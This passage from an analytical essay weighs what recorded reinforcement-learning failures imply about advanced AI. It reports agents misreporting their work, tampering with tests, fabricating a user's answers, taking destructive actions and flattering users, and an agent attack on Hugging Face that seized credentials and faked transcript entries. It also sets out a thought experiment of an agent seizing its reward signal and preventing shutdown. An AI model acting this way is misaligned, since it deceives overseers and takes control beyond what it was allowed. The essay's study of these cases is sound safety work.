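This drops to 5% when $p$ is about 22%, so 12 clean deployments rule out failure rates above about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. A failure rate of 15% would still produce 12 clean deployments about one time in seven. Ruling out failure rates above 5% would take 59 clean deployments.

Refuting the claim that *most* systems fail takes far fewer systems. If half of all systems failed, five randomly chosen ones would all succeed only about 3% of the time. The eight business systems exceed that number, but they aren't a random sample. At the publication rates in the example above, nine out of ten published cases would be successes even if half of all systems failed, so eight published successes in a row would occur 43% of the time. At those same rates, twelve published successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 72%.

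The eight systems aren't independent either. Alibaba built three of them and Meta built two, and systems from one company probably share engineers, safeguards and testing habits. Rawat also insists on documented safeguards, which favours careful firms. The failures aren't independent of each other, since OpenAI trained both GPT-4o and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. "No known harm" means little where nobody measured the effects on customers or competitors.

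### What incident collections hold

Incident collections have the opposite bias because they contain only failures. Even a complete collection would not be enough to tell whether half of all systems fail or one in a thousand.

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups. The largest are scams (27) and political influence operations (25), where people mostly used AI to deceive other people. Agents and cybersecurity account for 11, and economic harms such as pricing for 5. None of the groups is for RL, so finding RL failures would require researching each entry separately. The database describes its early collection as "intentionally broad", and its examples of incidents include a trading algorithm that causes a flash crash, though the 2010 crash showed that such an algorithm may not involve any learning.

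Atherton warns against using the size of a group of incidents to measure how often something happens. This batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because reports about an election there prompted him to go back through older local news. New entries can also describe old events. An allegation that fuel-pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices is dated June 2022, about four years before the database added it.

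The AI Incident Database charts reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time from an incident to the first published report. This is different from detection lag, because a developer may learn of a failure long before the press does, or after.

Most of the database's entries come from the news, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* describes its totals as too low. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor with about 17,600 incidents and hazards, also drawn from news. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share adjusts for growth in AI coverage, but more product announcements would also lower it, even if AI systems were no safer.

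In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that news reports favour novel, emotional or deadly incidents and miss technical ones. They searched X for screenshots and shared chat logs that showed signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't want. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They identified 698 incidents from more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. Because they found the posts by searching for words associated with scheming, the resulting figure of 0.4% doesn't estimate how often conversations in general involve it.

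A larger collection covers agents specifically. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 complaints that users posted on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The site describes them as "reports, not verified events". A language model labelled them, and one report can have several labels. These are some of the main ones:

| Label | Share of reports | Number of reports |
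|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness (going further than the user wanted) | 43% | 1,566 |
| Misalignment of some other kind | 43% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions, such as deleting files | 17% | 622 |
| Sycophancy towards the user | 9% | 328 |
| Reward hacking | 6% | 217 |
| Tampering with tests | 1% | 45 |

By the same model's ratings, 79% of the incidents did minor damage or none, and 121 were severe.

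An essay with the same title describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, although only 217 reports have that label. The collection's builders include overeagerness in that total because they think training rewarded agents more for finishing a task than for respecting limits. That may well be true of many reports, but the collection doesn't test it, and a vague request or an ordinary bug could produce the same complaint.

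METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more carefully chosen. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with how much it publishes than with how badly its models behave.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

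### Counts that include uses

To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how often people used the system without trouble. METR's and Anthropic's cheating rates mostly describe tests and training runs. The best available figures on customers' use cover coding agents, because some programmers publish complete logs of their sessions. No comparable count exists for recommenders or pricing programs.

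Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 such sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118, or 78 per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. About 90% made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The 90% figure is rough, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

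This method finds only failures that a developer noticed and complained about. A language model first flagged 29,896 episodes, but a second check rejected 46% of them, often because the developer had not been dissatisfied. Some of the 3,607 user reports may be mislabelled in a similar way.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce used a language model to search 8,600 sessions for failures, whether or not anyone had complained, and a second model to challenge every case the first rated severe. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its work without permission. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview the user, but its broken question tool returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's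 decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

At these rates, a developer who ran five sessions each working day would see each kind of severe failure about once every two weeks. But the developers studied chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical. The two studies also share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

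The number of incidents can rise even as the failure rate per session falls. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents on X rose 4.9-fold in under six months, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Tang and colleagues found that failures per session fell over time, although broken instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of them. The two studies measure different things, but both results could be true of the same behaviour. If people use agents ten times as much and the failure rate halves, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

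Counting failed systems rather than failed sessions makes popular systems look worse. An agent that does serious damage once in a million sessions would probably count as a failed system within days if people ran a million sessions a day, while a much worse agent with a hundred users might go years without a recorded failure. The claim that RL systems soon fail is usually about systems, so it has this problem. The session counts also don't show how many of the failures come from RL, because neither study compared agents trained with different rewards.

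### Reward reports

The developer knows, or could find out, most of what the table lists as unknown. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers record this information in a standard document and keep it up to date while the system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the aim of the system, the people it affects, its technical design, its test results and plans for maintenance.

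Several entries would help to fill in the table:

- The dates when each reward was in force.
- "Oversight metrics", which the developer monitors but leaves out of the reward, with the reason for leaving them out.
- Known cases of reward hacking in similar systems, and how this one avoids them.
- "Update triggers", events that oblige the developer to review the report, such as a metric crossing a safety limit.
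- A changelog of what the developer changed, when and why.

For GPT-4o, sycophancy would have been an obvious oversight metric, and the changelog would have recorded the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI might still have released the update, but staff would have had to explain why they weren't measuring a risk they had already discussed.

Gilbert and colleagues drew up a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Drafting it led them to ask how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its operation. They intend the reports for any system that developers keep retraining on its own results, whether or not they call it RL. This scope would be useful for feeds and pricing software, where outsiders often can't tell whether a system uses RL.

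If firms could choose whether to file a report, those with failures to hide would probably file fewer, and the publication bias would return. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, an earlier white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), recommended making the reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical areas, with trade regulators and standards agencies among the readers. It isn't obvious that petrol pricing or chatbot behaviour would count as safety-critical. The template also has no question about how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes, so a regulator who wanted failure rates would have to add one.

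## How much the cases should count as evidence about advanced AI

Four AI systems from 2025 and 2026 probably or certainly caused trouble because of what their training rewarded. How far this should change anyone's view of more capable systems depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio multiplies the odds:

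$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A long list of incidents can persuade people in roughly the following way. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 30% chance, then hears of a failure that had a 90% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds go from 30:70 to 45:70, a probability of 39%. Ten such failures, if independent, would multiply the original odds by about 58 and bring the probability to 96%.

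But we can't multiply the likelihood ratios of failures that share a cause. If all ten happened because designers reward whatever is easy to count, the first is evidence of that habit, and we would expect the other nine either way. The probability then stays near 39%. The four systems probably amount to about two independent pieces of evidence, because GPT-4o and Meta's test chatbot both learned from users' approval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's agents both learned from automatic scores. Two pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability from 30% to 49%.

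With the same numbers, a clean record is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a failure has a 90% chance under $H$ and a 60% chance otherwise, then a clean record has a 10% chance under $H$ and a 40% chance otherwise. That likelihood ratio of one quarter lowers a 30% probability of $H$ to about 10%. So people who expected failure nearly everywhere should become much less confident in $H$ when a system succeeds, provided they would have heard about a failure. For most business systems, they probably wouldn't have.

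### Three hypotheses about advanced AI

People who cite these cases may have any of three hypotheses in mind: that advanced AI will exploit flaws in its rewards, that this will do harm on a large scale, or that people will lose control of it for good. One case can be good evidence for the first and almost none for the third. With invented numbers, this is what a coding agent that fakes its test results might do to a 30% belief in each:

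| Hypothesis | Chance of the case if true | Chance if false | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will exploit flawed rewards | 90% | 15% | 6 | 72% |
| This will do harm on a large scale | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| People will lose control for good | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |

The last ratio is small because coding agents would probably have faked tests in 2025 even if people were going to keep control of AI forever.

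Rose Hadshar, a researcher with the AI Impacts project, looked for evidence for each step of the argument that AI could be an existential risk. In September 2023 she asked on a forum for real-world examples, because almost all the known ones came from demonstrations or toy settings (*Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims*). The examples in the thread were unimpressive. One was a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner had rewarded speed and discouraged it from touching anything with its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Another was the Bing chatbot's threats, but Hadshar said she didn't see how they related to gaming a specification.

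The following month, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. She found only sparse evidence, all of it from demonstrations, of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. She knew of no public example of a misaligned system seeking power in the real world.

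Her main example of harm from a deployed system was a healthcare program that used patients' predicted costs to measure how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients' care because they have less access to it, so the program rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. The program predicted costs and did not learn by trial and reward, so even this example is weak evidence about RL.

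Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, and no sceptics. Several said empirical evidence played only a small part in their concern. One guessed that their concern was based 60% on arguments and 40% on examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air". These researchers were concerned in 2023 despite the lack of real cases, so new cases shouldn't add much to their concern.

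The record has changed most on specification gaming, for which there are now examples from released chatbots and coding agents. The evidence of power-seeking is less clear. Hadshar uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's definition, on which a system seeks power if it actively tries to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of a problem with its objectives. Power here means whatever helps with a wide range of aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took login details, administrator rights and a base on another company's systems, all of which count as power in this sense. But the published accounts describe this access as a means of passing a test, not as something the agents set out to keep. So the record now has a borderline example of power-seeking, where in 2023 it had none.

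OpenAI attributes the agents' message board to a habit of teamwork that spread beyond the settings where the company had trained them to cooperate. This resembles goal misgeneralisation. But as Hadshar cautions, outsiders see only what a system does, and can't tell which goal it has learned or whether it has one.

### The same fault in unlike systems

A boat-racing program, Meta's test chatbot and a coding agent have little in common except that each was trained to raise a number. All three learned to raise it without achieving what it stood for. If one company's carelessness or one type of model were to blame, the fault should have appeared only in that company's systems or that type of model. Hadshar adds that people behave similarly when schools, hospitals and economic policymakers set targets. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people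 make it a target.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists several reasons why pushing harder on a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal. Any measure contains some error, so a search for the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. A measure may also track the goal only within the usual range of behaviour, as points did in the boat race. Or the measure and the goal may have moved together only because of a third factor, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal.

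Several systems can also cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. In one of Manheim's models, a measure rises with the goal up to a certain level, but raising it further harms the goal. If that level is 10 and four firms' programs each add 3, every program looks safe when tested alone, but together they reach 12. Alibaba's thousand advertisers had a mild version of this problem when their programs probably all chased the same clicks.

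Manheim thought such failures were already happening "largely unnoticed", and used this to answer people who think worries about AI are premature. One of his examples is Enron, which could legally move electricity prices by choosing when to shut down power plants for maintenance, because the market set prices by a known formula. People devised that scheme, so it is evidence that the opportunity exists, but not that programs have learned to use it.

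All this supports the first hypothesis well. It supports the second only if exploitation stays common or becomes more damaging as systems improve.

### Do more capable systems exploit rewards more?

Two studies from 2022 suggested that harder optimisation does more damage. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave RL programs slightly wrong rewards in simulated tasks, such as traffic control, and varied how capable the programs were. More capable programs often earned more reward while doing worse at the real task. In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger neural networks learned to hold some cars back so that the rest could drive faster. Hadshar notes that such changes in behaviour were sometimes sudden. When they were, a test of a slightly weaker program would have given no warning.

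Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the reward models behind chatbots. A large reward model played the part of people's true preferences, and smaller ones learned from its judgements. The researchers then selected or trained answers to score well with a small model and checked what the large one thought of them. When they picked the best of many candidate answers, the true score followed

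$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of moving, and $\beta$ is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that benefit. The true score rises until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, then falls, and is back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The score from the small model keeps rising throughout.

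More training data and larger reward models postponed the decline. Larger chatbots gained less from the optimisation but didn't overshoot more, so the damage in this experiment came from optimising too hard against a weak reward model.

Larger reward models are not always better, however. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available ones on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit a weakness. Depending on the model, they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. The largest, with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. One model picked the good answer only 21% of the time when the alteration removed hedges. Gao and colleagues varied size while keeping the rest of their set-up similar, whereas public models also differ in their training data, which may matter more than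 size.

For agents that use tools, the most useful comparison is in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version with additional RL training. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests. Since the two models have the same origin, RL is a likely cause of the difference. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and RL improved R1-Zero's reasoning as well as changing its tendencies.

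Comparisons between different models suggest the opposite. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of coding problems, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less than its weaker ones, and there was no significant trend over time across all developers. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between an agent's score on tests it could see and its score on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. This measure may slightly favor strong models, because a weak model can fail the hidden tests through lack of ability without trying to cheat.

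A third result helps explain the others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play text-based games in which the researchers could check for cheating, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of its tasks honestly and cheats on half the rest, or 20% of the total. A better agent that can solve 90% honestly, and also cheats on half the rest, cheats on only 5%. If users then give the better agent harder tasks, and it can solve only 60% of them honestly, it will cheat on 20% again.

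On this account, a fixed benchmark would show improvement even if the tendency to cheat had not changed. *EvilGenie* warns that its downward trend comes from a fixed set of problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Models that remembered earlier games tended to cheat again once they had started.

*EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models, which seems right. The evidence doesn't show that more capable systems cheat more often, but the damage a cheat can do grows with capability. A model that can only edit a test file produces a broken program, while one that can break into servers may attack a company to get the same score. The size of the worst cases matters more for the hypothesis about large-scale harm than the average rate of cheating on a benchmark.

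### Whether recommenders resemble advanced AI

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that recommenders are a good place to practice for advanced AI. Both need to use imperfect feedback to learn what people value, and because recommenders already have billions of users, researchers would soon find out which ideas work. They guessed, with very low confidence, that making recommenders serve their users well would solve between 1% and 10% of the same problem for advanced AI.

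Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments and elsewhere. He thinks the central problem with advanced AI is that it acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders don't do this. One of the post's authors replied that recommenders trained with RL can carry out complex new sequences of actions, and that they constantly face new situations because the world keeps changing. Shah answered that most RL systems are better described as "repeating things that worked well in the past", though he allowed that the largest projects of the time, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

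The authors also conceded in 2021 that the evidence of harm from recommenders was weak. A Netflix engineer asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender serves its users' interests, since people certainly prefer its suggestions to random ones. Without such a measure, it is hard to say whether recommenders have failed, let alone what their record implies about other systems.

What we know of these systems mostly supports Shah's main point. YouTube's recommender learns without forecasting anything, and the pricing programs in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues had to relearn collusion when paired with a competitor they hadn't trained with. An agent that understood the benefits of collusion would have adapted much sooner.

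The agents of 2026 are different. Even if each step of the Hugging Face attack resembled something that training had rewarded, together the steps formed a plan for a new situation. Shah's objection therefore greatly weakens the evidence from recommenders and pricing programs, but not the evidence from agents. The record for agents is under two years old and comes mainly from a few companies, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems fail. But its best cases resemble advanced AI far more closely than any case Vendrov and Nixon could cite in 2019.

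### Ordinary failures in ordinary software

Complex software often fails, whether or not it learns. A bug in hand-written code lost Knight Capital more money in 45 minutes than anyone has traced to a flawed reward. A failure of an RL system is therefore unsurprising, and many of the recorded failures were mild. If a failure is nearly as likely with sound rewards as with flawed ones, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is only weak evidence that the rewards were flawed.

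The direction of the failure is more informative. The new version of GPT-4o could have become rude, dull, evasive or forgetful, but it became flattering, as we would expect from a reward based on users' approval. Suppose a flawed reward always led to flattery, while other causes were equally likely to lead to any of the five failures. Flattery would then be five times as likely with a flawed reward as without one, a likelihood ratio of 5. This is good evidence about rewards, but it doesn't show that more advanced systems will fail catastrophically.

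The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continuity between past and future AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new tools. In their view, a capable system doesn't automatically gain power, because people decide what to put it in charge of and have reason to try it on less important work first. They favour familiar safeguards such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs.

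The business systems, with their narrow choices and fallbacks, fit this picture well. The agents fit it less well, because OpenAI hadn't given them control of anyone's servers. They took it during a test, before the company had decided whether the research model was fit for any job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security would have prevented this. The incident is a reason to apply their safeguards to testing as well as to products.

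### Does repair show that trial and error works?

OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and Meta's researchers found a setting that avoided the repeated goodbyes. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view see such corrections as evidence that AI can become safe the way other technologies have, through a long series of failures and repairs.

Developers might also misread a warning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the interviewer asks whether they could mistake a system's deception for an ordinary fault and then release a more powerful version. Shah thinks it would be strange if nobody noticed a system deliberately hiding information, and expects people to see a clear problem and act on it.

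Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this process of repairing systems after they fail stops working once a failure can kill everyone. Developers can study weaker systems for as long as they like, but the first system able to overpower humanity will differ from all of them in that respect, and the repairs have to work on it the first time. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

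These are roughly the predictions that follow from each view:

| | Repair keeps working | Repair eventually stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Early failures | People survive and correct them | The same |
| Warnings | Developers usually act in time | Developers often miss them or carry on |
| Fixes | Mostly carry over to stronger systems | Often fail on stronger systems |
| The most powerful systems | Their failures remain correctable | One failure is beyond correction |

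The two views make the same predictions about early failures, so people's success in correcting them so far doesn't favour either view. The history up to now could be exactly the same whether the first unsurvivable failure is five years away or never comes. For the same reason, early failures don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Only the middle two rows contain something we can check.

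OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack supports the pessimists. The company had three warnings between May and early July, but still resumed its evaluations days before the attack. Shah was right that people would notice deception, since investigators found faked entries in the agents' transcripts, but not until a month after the attack.

The evidence on whether fixes work is mixed. In September another OpenAI agent got past new safeguards, but OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Some improvements in training have carried over to newer models. GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did, and Anthropic reports that its newer models are less likely to explain away signs that a target is real.

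One incident in which several warnings went unused shows that developers can fail to act in time. To estimate how often this happens, we would need to know how many other warnings led to a quiet fix, and companies rarely disclose those fixes. The incidents should make people somewhat more pessimistic about whether companies respond well to warnings. They are much weaker evidence about whether an uncorrectable failure is possible.

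### An argument that needs no incidents

Some researchers argue from theory that a sufficiently advanced RL system would be dangerous, regardless of the record of today's systems. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what a very capable agent would conclude about where its reward comes from.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the usual problem of a bad measure doesn't arise. But the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number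 in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a test is worth its cost. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the camera is what counts. The test takes one step and costs that step's reward of 0.6. If the camera does count, the agent can show it a 1 and gain 0.4 in every later step. With $T$ steps left, the test pays on average if

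$$0.1 \times 0.4 \times T > 0.6$$

which is true for any $T$ above 15. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead wouldn't bother, but one that plans a million steps ahead would run the test even if it thought the camera explanation very unlikely.

The agent would then want to protect the camera. In The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues argue that more energy can always reduce the risk that something will interfere with it, whether an asteroid or a person. The agent would gain a little by reducing that risk from one in a million to one in ten million, so it would never have enough energy, and would leave none for people to grow food. That conclusion needs several assumptions. Cohen goes through the first five in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

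1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and runs tests when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the box explanation.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. It is possible to gain enough power to secure the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

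Cohen says that some of these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one that involves a planet, a computer and people who could change the score. The program would never seriously consider the second explanation, and it can only move chess pieces anyway. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and believes it could be safe. Making an agent short-sighted might also help, because it would gain nothing from protecting its reward for the long term. Cohen and colleagues also consider training an agent to imitate people, to avoid risks, or to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They have concerns about all of these proposals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise expects tampering to become a bigger problem as systems improve, but finds that some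 designs give an agent no incentive to tamper.

One interviewer suggested that altering its own memory to show a maximum reward would be easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so it would still need to prevent that.

A deeper objection is that trained systems may not seek reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a reward shapes a policy's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A chatbot whose raters liked politeness may be polite without seeking high ratings. A 2023 note limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world, such as the one YouTube used. Cohen's argument is about agents that plan using beliefs about where their reward comes from, so both arguments could be right about different systems.

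The step to a loss of control is also disputed. Hadshar relies partly on mathematical proofs that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps many options open, which is a form of power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges using such results to predict that AI will disempower people.

The argument doesn't rest on past cases, but the Hugging Face attack is relevant to some of its assumptions. The agents formed a detailed theory of how the scorer worked and looked for ways to interfere with it, much as the first assumption predicts. They did so in an evaluation, where a high score would not have changed them. This is some evidence against the view that trained models don't pursue scores, although a habit left over from training could produce the same behavior.

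But their theory was wrong, because the scorer never read their transcripts. They were far from the ideal agent in the argument, which easily tests its beliefs and acts on the results. Cohen's conclusion also depends on an agent being able to gain enough power to secure its reward for good and to beat people who are trying to stop it, and no incident so far has tested either ability.
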